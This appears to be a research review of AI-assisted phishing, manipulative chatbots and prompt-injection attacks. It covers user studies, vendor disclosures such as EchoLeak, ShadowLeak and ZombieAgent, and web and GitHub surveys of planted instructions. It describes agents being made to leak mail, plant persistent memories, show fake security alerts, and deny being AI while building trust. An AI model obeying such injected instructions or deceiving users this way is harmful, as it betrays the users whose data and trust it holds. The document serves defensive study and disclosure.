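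The study also does not show which chatbot writes the most dangerous e-mails. Recipients clicked on 8 of 91 e-mails from Meta's assistant, 3 of 83 from Grok, 1 of 22 from Claude and none of 33 from GPT. GPT's result is compatible with a true click rate of up to 10%, which is higher than the 8.8% observed for Meta.

Heiding and Lermen call their compliance results a snapshot, and the leading companies have since replaced the models tested. The Braunschweig experiment is newer, but it used small open models, so its results don't indicate how readily a current commercial chatbot would refuse.

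### Personal details that fit and details that don't

At Braunschweig, the tailored e-mails worked less well on employees about whom more was publicly known. Employees with little public information clicked on 12.7% of the e-mails, and those with the most clicked on 6.3%. When Czybik and colleagues compared the e-mails with the profiles behind them, they found that the models had paraphrased the longer profiles more loosely and drifted away from the person's actual work. This may be a weakness of small models that better ones will not share.

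Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, studied what makes personal details in phishing e-mails effective. They recruited 180 working adults in the US through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant gave details about their job, and GPT-4o used them to write eight phishing e-mails at four levels of personal detail. The participants, who knew the e-mails were fake, rated how convincing each was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

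The odds that someone chose the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling over the three steps from lowest to highest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). Average ratings rose much less, by 2.4 points out of 100 per level, because details that matched people's routines made a message more believable, but wrong or vague ones could make it easier to recognize as a scam.

Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which used public social media data, likewise found AI-written e-mails less suspicious the more personal they were. They rated these e-mails as slightly more realistic than a second group rated real phishing e-mails. Both experiments measured opinions, not behaviour. People who know they are looking at phishing may be warier than they would be at work, or may underestimate how easily they would be fooled on a busy day.

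### A week of friendly conversation

In romance-baiting scams, criminals spend weeks building an emotional bond with someone by text message, then steer them towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an AI could build the trust these scams depend on.

Researchers told volunteers from a university community that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, for a study of how relationships form online. One of the two was an AI agent, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI if asked. On the last day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. Participants also gave the AI higher trust scores and sent it most of their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener".

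With 22 participants, the gap amounts to about six people, and another ten had dropped out before the end. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their job, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have more practice and stronger motives. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can pass as a person for a week and win someone's trust, but poor evidence that it would outperform a professional scammer.

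The ethics board allowed the deception on condition that the team explained it immediately afterwards. Conversations had to stay platonic, and staff watched for signs of distress. The researchers ran romance-baiting conversations through three common content filters, which flagged none of them, because friendly chat contains nothing that such filters are designed to detect.

### Chatbots told to collect personal details

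Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat draw out the name of a journalist, who was played by a researcher. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tried covert questioning on 502 real participants in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. In this study, the instructions came from the chatbot's operator, in the system prompt, rather than from a planted web page.

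The participants came from Prolific, had used chatbots before and received $4 for about 20 minutes. They knew only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot, and they could chat about whatever they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three open models with one of four system prompts. One prompt left the chatbot ordinary. The "direct" version asked for personal details at every turn, and the "benefit" version was told to answer the user's question first and then ask for details. The "reciprocal" version also offered sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

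People told the ordinary chatbots almost nothing about themselves. All three steered versions obtained significantly more personal data, and over 90% of their users disclosed something. Other participants instead saw a form that asked for personal data in return for a more personalised chat, and only 24% of them entered anything. Users most often told the chatbots their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income.

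The direct and benefit chatbots collected the most details, in roughly equal amounts, but some of those details were made up. The researchers compared some answers with the participants' Prolific records and identified 40 people who had given false information. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or benefit chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to an ordinary one. The reciprocal chatbots collected fewer details, but a larger share of them were true, which a fraudster would probably prefer.

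Users of the direct and benefit versions said that the chatbot asked for too much and that its questions were less relevant. They showed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct version and a fifth of those with the benefit version. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one wrote, but most of them kept answering. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal version, although a few found its stories artificial. On average, participants trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot and thought its questions just as justified.

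The experiment covered a single session and used models that were already modest by 2025 standards. Participants may also have trusted a university's chatbot more than they would an unknown company's. Zhan and colleagues used open models to keep every conversation on their own servers. They explained the real purpose at the end and let people withdraw their data.

### What people reveal without saying it

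The team decided not to publish the conversations, even with names removed. A sequence of jobs and dates can be enough to identify someone, and a language model makes the search easier. This is a form of attribute inference, in which a model works out personal characteristics that the writer never stated. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier research that inferred people's location, income, age and sex in this way with GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 3.

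So the participants who answered vaguely, for example by naming a region but not a city, may have protected themselves less than they thought. According to Zhan and colleagues, there was still little research in 2025 on how far false or incomplete answers mislead a model. The three models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models are more capable and can probably infer at least as much, but their error rates can't be determined from the older results.

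Often the information is already public, so no inference is necessary. In the 2024 phishing experiment, the AI system compiled accurate and useful profiles for 88% of its targets and picked the wrong person for 4%. Czybik and colleagues at Braunschweig started with only e-mail addresses and found public information linked to about half of them.

### Would people notice a hijacked assistant?

Zhan's participants had never used their chatbot before, so they couldn't tell whether it was behaving unusually. Someone whose own assistant is hijacked has months of experience with it, which could make a sudden change easier to spot or make the person less inclined to check. There is some reason to worry about the second possibility, because participants, including those who had talked to the steered chatbots, said they would be about as willing to give the same information to a commercial product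 such as ChatGPT.

One possible remedy is to point out manipulation as it happens. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants recruited through Prolific discuss a topic with a manipulative agent as part of a half-hour session. Some see flags on individual messages, which they can open to read about the tactic and the agent's hidden incentive. Others see no flags. The researchers compare how the two groups respond and how far their beliefs shift. The setup closely resembles a hijacked assistant, though the agent is manipulative by design and has no history with its user.

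In the 2024 experiment, people who were suspicious of an e-mail most often gave the sender as the reason. A link in an assistant's answer has no sender's address to check, so some users would probably click it more readily than one in an e-mail. The phishing experiments described here can't confirm this because all their links arrived by e-mail, and the study by Wang and colleagues can't either because its users were simulated.

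### From a click to a loss

An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked on an e-mail in the Reuters test told the researchers that he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. The victim, a bank or software can usually still stop a fraud at several points between a click and a loss. None of these experiments followed what happened after the click.

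Heiding and colleagues estimated how much money the clicks would bring in. They found no credible figure for how many clicks lead to a payment, so they used the median conversion rate in marketing, 2.35%. That rate is little more than a guess for fraud, since legitimate customers want the product. They took the average payment, $136, from an industry estimate. If 54% of recipients click, an e-mail earns 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.73, and costs about five cents to produce and send. At Braunschweig's click rate of 10%, it would still earn 32 cents. These sums leave out the work of getting money from someone who has clicked and the roughly $16,000 that the team estimated for building the system.

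The calculation does show why an AI can be useful to criminals without writing better than a person. The Braunschweig researcher could write eight or nine e-mails an hour, which would get about two clicks at a click rate of 24.2%. The AI needed 45 seconds per e-mail on one rented graphics processor, so it could send 80 an hour and get about eight clicks, at a cost of roughly $2.

Many romance-baiting scams operate from guarded compounds staffed partly by trafficking victims, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this forced labour still cost less than paying for access to commercial models. In one division that the team examined, 87% of the staff worked on finding people and winning their trust, the early stage that the week-long experiment imitated. The insiders said that senior staff take over when it is time to get the target to pay, because a mistake then can waste weeks of preparation.

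## Demonstrations on real products by security researchers

Security researchers look for ways a stranger could turn other companies' products, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, against their users. In the experiments with people, by contrast, the researchers set up the chatbots themselves. Security researchers usually publish their results through a process called disclosure, in which they make the live product misbehave on test accounts, tell the vendor privately and publish once the vendor has fixed the problem. Some vendors pay a reward, known as a bug bounty. A confirmed flaw may also get a CVE number, which identifies it in a public register of software vulnerabilities.

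A disclosure reports a test of one product on one day, so it doesn't show how often anyone has tried the attack, or how often it would work on mailboxes that the researcher did not prepare. Some researchers publish before there is a fix. The security company Tenable (2025), for example, released an advisory on a ChatGPT flaw, noting that a solution had "yet to be deployed".

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

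Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, can search the mail and files that an employee is allowed to open. In January 2025 the startup Aim Security found that a single e-mail from outside the employee's company could make Copilot leak that material. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune that his team had spent about three months working out how Copilot functions (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

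In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) retell Aim's account of the attack. An employee receives a stranger's e-mail that looks like normal business and later asks Copilot a question about work. While searching for an answer, Copilot finds the e-mail and follows the instructions in it. The answer doesn't mention the e-mail, and as it appears, internal information goes to the attacker's server. The employee notices, at most, what looks like a broken link.

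Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything, though they do have to use Copilot. Goldman writes that Copilot scans e-mail in the background, but in Reddy and Gujral's more detailed account, the data leaves only after the employee asks Copilot a question. This requirement is only a small obstacle to an attacker, because people who have an assistant tend to use it.

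The attack got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions, its filter for outgoing links and its list of permitted websites. Microsoft tried a fix in April, discovered further problems in May and then repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for a flaw of this kind. He said the fix took that long partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to find and brief the right teams at Microsoft. Aim waited for the complete fix and published on June 11.

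Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system", though Aim's researchers are the only people known to have used the attack, and Microsoft said that no customers were affected. In his note on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Willison describes the method as an extended variant of earlier attacks.

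### ShadowLeak and its sequel

In ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, an agent reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail account. The security company Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes how one e-mail in the inbox could make the agent take personal details from other messages and send them to an outside server. In the example, the agent took an employee's name and home address from an HR message. The user had connected Gmail and asked for research on that day's mail, but did not have to click on or approve anything.

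The data went out from OpenAI's servers, so nothing showed on the user's screen, and an employer monitoring its own network for leaks wouldn't have seen it either.

Radware reports that the attack succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but does not say how many tests it ran. The agent had recognised the earliest versions of the attack as malicious, and others before the final one worked only some of the time. Like CAISI's 81%, this is the success rate of a finished attack, not of an average malicious e-mail.

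Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on September 3. Later that month, Radware reported a new attack that got around the fix. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* covers this second attack, which Radware named ZombieAgent and OpenAI patched in mid-December. Like the first attack, it took data from connected services such as Gmail and needed only an e-mail and a user who gave ChatGPT some mail-related task.

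This time OpenAI restricted the agent more broadly. The agent may no longer open links from e-mails unless they appear in a well-known public index, according to the news digest Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. That should stop many attacks not yet invented, because it limits where the agent can send data, whatever instructions an e-mail contains. However, the agent still reads private mail and strangers' mail together.

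### Spying that outlasts the conversation

Radware also used ZombieAgent to change what ChatGPT remembers about its user, which SecurityWeek says could turn the agent into a "persistent spy tool". Greshake and colleagues had tried this technique, called memory poisoning, in 2023 by making an application of their own speak in a pirate accent. In Radware's attack, the planted memory made the agent collect sensitive information each time someone used it, according to TechIntelPro, a technology news site.

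In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT's Mac app to store an instruction that sent him everything the user typed and ChatGPT's replies in every later conversation. OpenAI blocked the route used to send him the text, but a web page could still plant entries in ChatGPT's memory. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) lists such persistence among seven weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT, alongside the theft of personal information.

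Most injections give a stranger only what the assistant can reach during one task. A planted memory can expose what the user writes later, and it remains even if the user deletes the original e-mail. Some marketers now plant memories too, so that assistants recommend their products.

### Superhuman's mail assistant

In January 2026 the mail app Superhuman had a similar flaw. Willison (2026) reports in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that a user only had to ask for a summary of recent mail for one untrusted message to make the assistant send an outsider the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones.

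The cause was one overly permissive entry in the list of web addresses the app could contact. The address belonged to a large, reputable company, but members of the public could also use it to collect data. Willison credits Superhuman with treating the report as a high-priority incident and issuing a fix.

### Two leaks from ChatGPT's sealed rooms

ChatGPT runs code in a container, a sealed-off environment without ordinary internet access. The security company Check Point found two ways out of these containers within a year.

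Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that a single malicious prompt could make ChatGPT leak the user's messages and uploaded files during a normal conversation. OpenAI fixed the flaw on February 20, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

In September, Check Point showed that containers belonging to different accounts could leave data for each other on an internal OpenAI service. An attacker could use this service to send tasks to another person's ChatGPT session and collect the results. In the demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's ordinary question and, in the same turn, retrieved e-mail data from the victim's connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session.

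The victim had to do more than in the e-mail attacks. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), they had to paste a malicious prompt, open a conversation that someone else had shared, or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that another person has configured). After that, a single ordinary message was enough. The Austrian trade outlet medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the only visible hint was a label beside the answer, which appeared after ChatGPT had already read the mail.

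OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes only Check Point's own demonstration, though its headline suggests real snooping. One sign that the weak spot mattered outside the tests is Check Point's statement to medianet that the later compromise of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, originated in the same service.

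### Closing a route or removing a condition

Each of these attacks needed all three of Willison's conditions (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out). Removing any one of them would have prevented the theft, but most of the fixes were narrower than that.

| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 (Reddy and Gujral) | Work mail, files and chats | E-mail from outside | Display of the answer | Closed the route; an option reportedly keeps outside messages away from Copilot |
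| ShadowLeak, 2025 (Radware) | Gmail | E-mail | Agent's web browsing | Closed the route, until ZombieAgent |
| ZombieAgent, 2025 (Particle.news) | Gmail and other connected services | E-mail or file | Agent's web browsing | Restricted links from e-mails in general |
| Superhuman, 2026 (Willison) | Dozens of e-mails | E-mail | A trusted web domain | Closed the route |
| ChatGPT sessions, September 2026 (eSecurity Planet) | Gmail | Prompt, shared chat or custom GPT | Internal service shared by accounts | Shut the service down |

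Only the reported Copilot option completely removes a condition for the attack. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches introduced a way to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in certain contexts. If Copilot never reads a stranger's e-mail, the stranger can't instruct it that way. But Copilot may then miss relevant information, such as a customer's complaint or a supplier's new price list, which is much of what many employees want help with.

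Users can remove a different condition themselves by disconnecting their mailbox from the assistant. eSecurity Planet recommends disconnecting any service one doesn't need, and points to a ChatGPT setting, "Always ask", that requires approval before a connected app acts. This setting leaves all three conditions in place and relies on the user to recognise a malicious request.

Closing one route makes an attacker start again, but researchers have found new routes within months. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in August and had received a report of its successor by the end of September. Check Point also needed only a few months to find its second leak from ChatGPT's containers. Other products can have the same problem. The United Nations University (UNU) describes CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot that the security company Varonis disclosed in 2026. One click let data leak from Gmail,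 Google Drive and Calendar. Microsoft has patched this flaw as well.

People outside these companies can't easily check whether criminals exploited these flaws before researchers found them. An EchoLeak victim might have seen a broken link, but ShadowLeak left nothing for the user to see, and any traces would have been in OpenAI's logs. A finding of "no evidence of exploitation" therefore depends heavily on what the vendor recorded and how thoroughly it searched.

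### False warnings in summaries

A scam requires only one of the three conditions, exposure to untrusted content, because the assistant can repeat a stranger's message to its user.

In 2025 Marco Figueroa demonstrated such an attack on Gemini, Google's assistant, in Gmail and published it through 0din, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. According to TechSpot, an e-mail made Gemini's summary include a warning that the user's Gmail account was compromised, with a phone number to call and a reference code to give. The user would have thought the warning came from Google. 0din rated the risk as moderate because the victim still has to act on the message. Google said it was adding several layers of protection against such attacks.

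The security company Permiso did much the same with Microsoft's assistant in early 2026. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* shows summaries that begin normally and end with a false alert, including a link, about a sign-in from an unknown device. The results depended on where the user asked for the summary. The "Summarize" button in Outlook sometimes detected the attack and refused, and sometimes produced a normal summary or one with traces of the planted text. Copilot's chat panel in Outlook was more resistant but still followed the planted instructions in some cases. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to include the false alert.

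That variation makes it hard to know whether "Copilot" is safe. Users see one assistant with one name, and an employee who gets a refusal in Outlook may well try again in Teams. A company also can't rely much on a test of a single interface.

In one of Permiso's tests, Copilot also looked up the user's recent Teams messages and added their content to the attacker's link in the false warning. Clicking the link could have sent those messages to the attacker.

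Microsoft handled the report quickly. Permiso submitted it on January 23, and Microsoft reproduced the behaviour by January 28. It completed the fix on March 11 and published a CVE entry the next day, crediting Permiso's Andi Ahmeti. Permiso says Microsoft traced the problem partly to how some programs displayed content and handled links, which suggests that this fix, too, blocked one route of attack.

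### ChatGPhish

Two months later, Permiso's *ChatGPhish* (2026) described a similar attack on ChatGPT that used web pages. A user opens a page in Firefox and asks ChatGPT to summarise it. The answer contains a proper summary followed by a false notice that someone has added a new device to the user's account. The notice comes with either a link or a QR code, which moves the victim to a phone, where the computer's protections don't apply. Permiso stresses that the fault was not in Firefox.

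The attack also allowed limited surveillance. When ChatGPT displayed the answer, Permiso's server could learn the user's IP address, browser type and the exact time. This is far less than the contents of a mailbox, but enough to confirm that a particular person had read a particular page.

Permiso argues that web pages are a more dangerous channel than e-mail, because e-mail passes through spam filters and years of training have made staff suspicious of it. The argument has some merit, but an attacker can e-mail anyone, whereas a victim has to find the page and then ask for a summary. Whoever controls a page could also put a fake warning directly on it. The advantage of using ChatGPT is that the warning seems to come from the assistant.

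OpenAI's response was much less clear than Microsoft's. Permiso first reported the issue on April 29, and OpenAI replied that the report lacked the detail needed to reproduce it. OpenAI's bounty programme classed a revised report as not applicable, then as a duplicate of an issue someone else had already reported. Permiso published its findings on May 29 without any word of a fix. The Register reproduced the attack the same day, according to *ChatGPhish* (2026), a summary by the software company CloudEagle. The duplicate label means OpenAI had already heard of the issue, so the dispute was more about whether ChatGPT's behaviour counted as a security flaw than whether it occurred.

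### A phishing page made to order

Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* (2026) describes a more elaborate fraud, which the company demonstrated on Copilot and ChatGPT. Radware planted the text in a shared document or an e-mail. In one test, the user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant created a web page that imitated Amazon's checkout, with fields for the password, home address and credit card, and told the user the answer was ready. Whatever the user entered went to Radware's server.

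This attack works even if the assistant has no private data, because the victim types it in. Someone who has disconnected every mailbox and file store could still have a credit card number stolen. Of the three conditions, the attack requires only exposure to untrusted content, which is the hardest one for people to give up.

In the other version, the assistant filled the page with what it already knew about the user, and opening the file sent that information out. The data in Radware's demonstrations included a full name, home address and phone number. It also included the times when the user usually went to a café and came home, which might be useful to a burglar or stalker.

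Both versions required more from the victim than EchoLeak did. The user had to click a link, download a file and open it, and in the shopping version also fill in a form. Radware argues that people would do this because they had started the conversation and were waiting for an answer. That is plausible, but Radware did not test it on anyone.

Microsoft passed the January report to its product team, while OpenAI's bounty programme classed it as not applicable. According to the reply relayed to Radware, OpenAI thought the report did not show how the attack differed from other cases in which someone persuades a victim to process or open a malicious file. OpenAI had a point, because the final step is familiar and a careful user can still refuse to open the file. But the assistant delivered this bait in reply to the user's own question, whereas ordinary phishing bait comes from a stranger and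 is usually the same for everyone. Radware later found that its attack no longer worked on either assistant, and neither company had told it what had changed.

### Support chatbots that write to customers

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, earned more than $50,000 in rewards by attacking companies' support chatbots over a few weekends. He presented the work at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference held in Las Vegas in 2026. The clearest case in *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) is a chatbot that sent a customer a phishing message from the company's real support address, which can make a scam more convincing than any imitation address could.

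The chatbot could email people a transcript of their chat and continue the conversation by email. It did not properly check who was writing, so De Ceukelaire could pose as the customer and have it send text of his choosing. The victim does not have to be using an assistant, and customers who followed the usual advice to check the sender's address would have found nothing wrong with it.

Other chatbots could look up or change accounts, and some disclosed a customer's data to the researcher in the same way. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also describe an agent that treated a $4,200 refund as approved because of a forged earlier message, and a chatbot that offered customers a nonexistent discount code. A human supervisor doesn't necessarily prevent these failures, because in several of their examples the employee who approves the agent's work sees a harmless message while the agent reads a different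 one.

Much of this was a failure of ordinary identity checks. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, points out that even a chatbot with no injection problem can be misused if its actions don't depend on who is really asking. Operators can fix those checks with familiar methods, such as requiring customers to log in before the agent opens their account. These methods are more reliable than any defense yet available against prompt injection.

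The three conditions are harder to avoid in a support agent than in a mail assistant, because a support agent has to read what strangers write and needs access to customer records if it answers questions about orders. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* describes how the security company Zenity had already shown this at DEF CON in 2025, by getting an agent on Microsoft's Copilot Studio platform to disclose records from a customer database. Zenity had built the agent itself, as a copy of a published example, and connected it to a test database, so no real customer's data was exposed. Microsoft paid $8,000 for the finding, and that particular injection stopped working. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a list of Zenity's demonstrations, reports that the team found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet.

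The $50,000 in rewards shows that companies took at least some of De Ceukelaire's findings seriously. He doesn't name the companies or say how many chatbots he tried, so the sum can't show how common the flaws are. He also found that an e-mail could make the AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser leak a login code when the user asked it to draft a reply, but Chrome's bug programme marked that report "Won't Fix".

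### E-mail that passes itself on

A hijacked mail assistant can also send the attack to other people. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had their mock mail assistant forward a planted message to the user's contacts. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi developed this into what they called a worm, the term for a program that copies itself from computer to computer. They built e-mail assistants on commercial and open models, including Google's Gemini Pro, and sent them a message that the assistants reproduced in their replies. The recipients' assistants could then reproduce it too. The message could also spread spam or collect personal details from the mail.

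The experiment used a closed test system, so it is closer to the laboratory evidence than to the disclosures. It also relied on assistants that answered mail automatically. A person who had to approve each message before it went out would interrupt the attack, provided they read the message.

Radware has since said that ZombieAgent could spread in a similar way inside an organisation, and TechIntelPro repeats the claim that it could create a "worm-like campaign". Radware's demonstrations make theft from a single account credible, but a chain of infections needs one assistant after another to follow the malicious instructions, and each may run under different settings. The outbreak grows if each hijacked assistant hijacks more than one other on average, and dies out if the average is below one. Neither Radware's disclosure nor the 2024 experiment shows which would happen in a real company.

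### Who reports the flaws, and who judges them

Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. While EchoLeak was in the news, Aim was offering temporary protections to clients who used other AI agents. Radware writes in its ShadowLeak post that cleaning up incoming e-mail is of limited use and that continuously monitoring the agent's behaviour works better. On the same page, it invites readers to try a test version of its own agent protection product. Permiso's post on ChatGPhish appears under an announcement of its new security product for agents.

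This is no reason to dismiss the findings, since the companies have the skill and a motive to look, and few others would spend three months on Copilot's inner workings. But it affects how they write. They publish the attacks that worked, give them alarming names, and often add that the same method would work on many other products. In the ShadowLeak tests, for instance, Radware stole data only through Gmail, but it inferred, perhaps rightly, that Google Drive, Outlook, Teams, GitHub and several other services were open to the same pattern.

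Vendors also have an interest in rejecting reports, because a report they class as "not applicable" normally earns no reward and puts no flaw on the public record. Their admissions are therefore stronger evidence than their denials. Microsoft reproduced the false Copilot alerts and published a CVE entry, which leaves little doubt about them. OpenAI acknowledged ShadowLeak and confirmed that it had retired the service behind the September leak. The only evidence for the made-to-order phishing page is Radware's own account. OpenAI did not accept it as a flaw, Microsoft only forwarded the report, and nobody else can now repeat the test because the attack no longer works.

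## Hidden instructions found on the web, on GitHub and in email

In the demonstrations on real products, security researchers planted the instructions on accounts they controlled. Other teams have searched for instructions planted by strangers. The most useful of these studies also report how much they searched, because the number of finds alone doesn't show how common such instructions are.

### Eight pages in a million

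Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They reviewed the 27,860 matches, judging similar ones as a group, and found that more than half were other content, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

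The team confirmed 15,387 planted instructions, of which 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The researchers searched these two for the phrases directly, so almost every result was a hit, and the results can't show how common the practice is. Common Crawl alone gives a fairer estimate of 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion, or about 8 per million. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) gives roughly 13 per million for the same study because it divides the finds from all three sources by the number of Common Crawl pages.

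The 9,676 pages belong to 285 hosts, about one host in 87,000. Some owners repeat the same text on many pages, and 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions across all three sources.

Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Another 18% were in material that other people supplied to a site, such as job advertisements, and just under 2% were in comments and similar posts. A stranger's comment on an otherwise harmless page most resembles the attacks in the laboratory tests. The team found such posts on 127 pages, or roughly one in nine million.

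### What the instructions are for

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make AI systems reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

The figures cover all three sources and add up to more than 15,387 because one instruction can have several purposes. Most of the text targets scrapers, which are programs that copy web content in bulk. A site owner who tells scrapers not to train on a page isn't attacking anyone's assistant. Trying to make them output random numbers is more hostile, but it isn't an attempt to take users' money.

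The 1,521 promotional instructions are closer to spam. They were meant to make AI systems recommend a product, cite a page as the authority on its subject or write only positive reviews, and 48 instructions praised a job candidate. Of the 13 instructions that were meant to extract data, nine targeted only the system prompt and four targeted other secrets.

About 87% of the instructions were hidden from human readers. Only 236 were visible, and another 1,583 had disappeared by the time the researchers checked in January 2026. People who look at a page before giving it to an assistant will therefore usually miss the instruction. Hiding alone doesn't prove bad intent, since a notice meant for machines doesn't need to appear on the screen.

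Planted text also tends to stay up. The team found archived copies of some of the pages from a year earlier, and two thirds of those copies already contained an instruction.

### Do models obey what is out there?

To test how these instructions affect models, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, from bare text to the web server's full response, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models reading bare text. Closed commercial models followed it in 5 of 800 trials across all formats.

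Bare text is riskier because the conversion removes the signs that something was hidden, so the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page. The low rates for the fuller formats are partly misleading. When models were given the server's full response, the input was too long in about a quarter of the trials, so they produced no summary that could be hijacked. In six trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction and then obeyed it.

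The 8% is not the chance that a web page will take over someone's assistant. Models that obeyed usually wrote a strange summary, and they had no tools to do anything worse. The sample also counted each distinct instruction once, whether it appeared on one page or thousands.

The web count allows a rough guess at how many planted instructions an ordinary user's assistant encounters, which simulated mailboxes could not show. An assistant that read 100 random pages a day would come across one about every three and a half years. But assistants read search results rather than random pages, and someone who wants to reach shoppers will write for the searches shoppers make. The team found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites, with exceptions that included shopping and job listings.

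Hidden instructions can be far more common where writers expect an AI to read their text and have something to gain. Nakibly and Babo cite a study of automated hiring that found them in about 1% of real CVs, over a thousand times the rate for web pages.

### Google's scan

In April 2026 Google reported a scan of the same archive, which grows by two to three billion pages a month. Its staff searched for well-known injection phrases, had the company's Gemini model judge the matches, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, promotion, attempts to keep AI systems away and some well-meant guidance on how to summarise a page. One site tried to lure AI systems to a second page that would never finish loading.

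Few of the instructions were meant to steal data, and those were crude. Google's example is a site author's experiment. Other pages contained instructions for an assistant to delete the files on its user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. It saw little sign that anyone was using the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, readers can't tell whether it rose from 2,500 pages to 3,300 or from 25 to 33, which could easily be chance. The archive also leaves out most social media, including Facebook, LinkedIn and X, because it skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers. Google plans to study these sites separately.

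Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered this scan and one that the security company Forcepoint published the same week. It described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up with 'traps'". That describes the trend fairly, but most of the planted text isn't a trap for the person using the assistant.

### Forty-three attacks on GitHub

On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, agents now sort bug reports, review proposed changes and write code. Anyone with an account can file a bug report, and the agent that reads it may hold access keys to the project. This makes GitHub a likely place for planted instructions to work, if they work anywhere.

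Nakibly and Babo of Radware searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments, most of them from June to September 2026. They looked for any text that an agent receives but GitHub does not show to people, rather than for known phrases. They then narrowed the results with two language models and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

The researchers confirmed 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI, or 16 per million examined. In two thirds of these, projects were leaving notes for their own agents, for example to stop two agents from taking the same job. Others told an AI reviewer which language to write in, or asked contributors' agents to leave certain fields to humans. Only 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items examined.

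Nineteen of the attacks tried to steal secrets such as access keys. Sixteen tried to use the agent for a side job, and eight tried to forge its verdict, for example by getting a sorting agent to pass a report it should have held back. One of the side jobs targeted a small Discord game whose owner had a coding agent that turned players' requests into code. A player asked for a new command and hid in the request a secret award of a million points to that player.

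There were fewer than 43 attackers, because one account filed eleven of the side jobs on one day. It filed them as bait reports in its own projects, instructing any agent that picked up the work to promote the account first.

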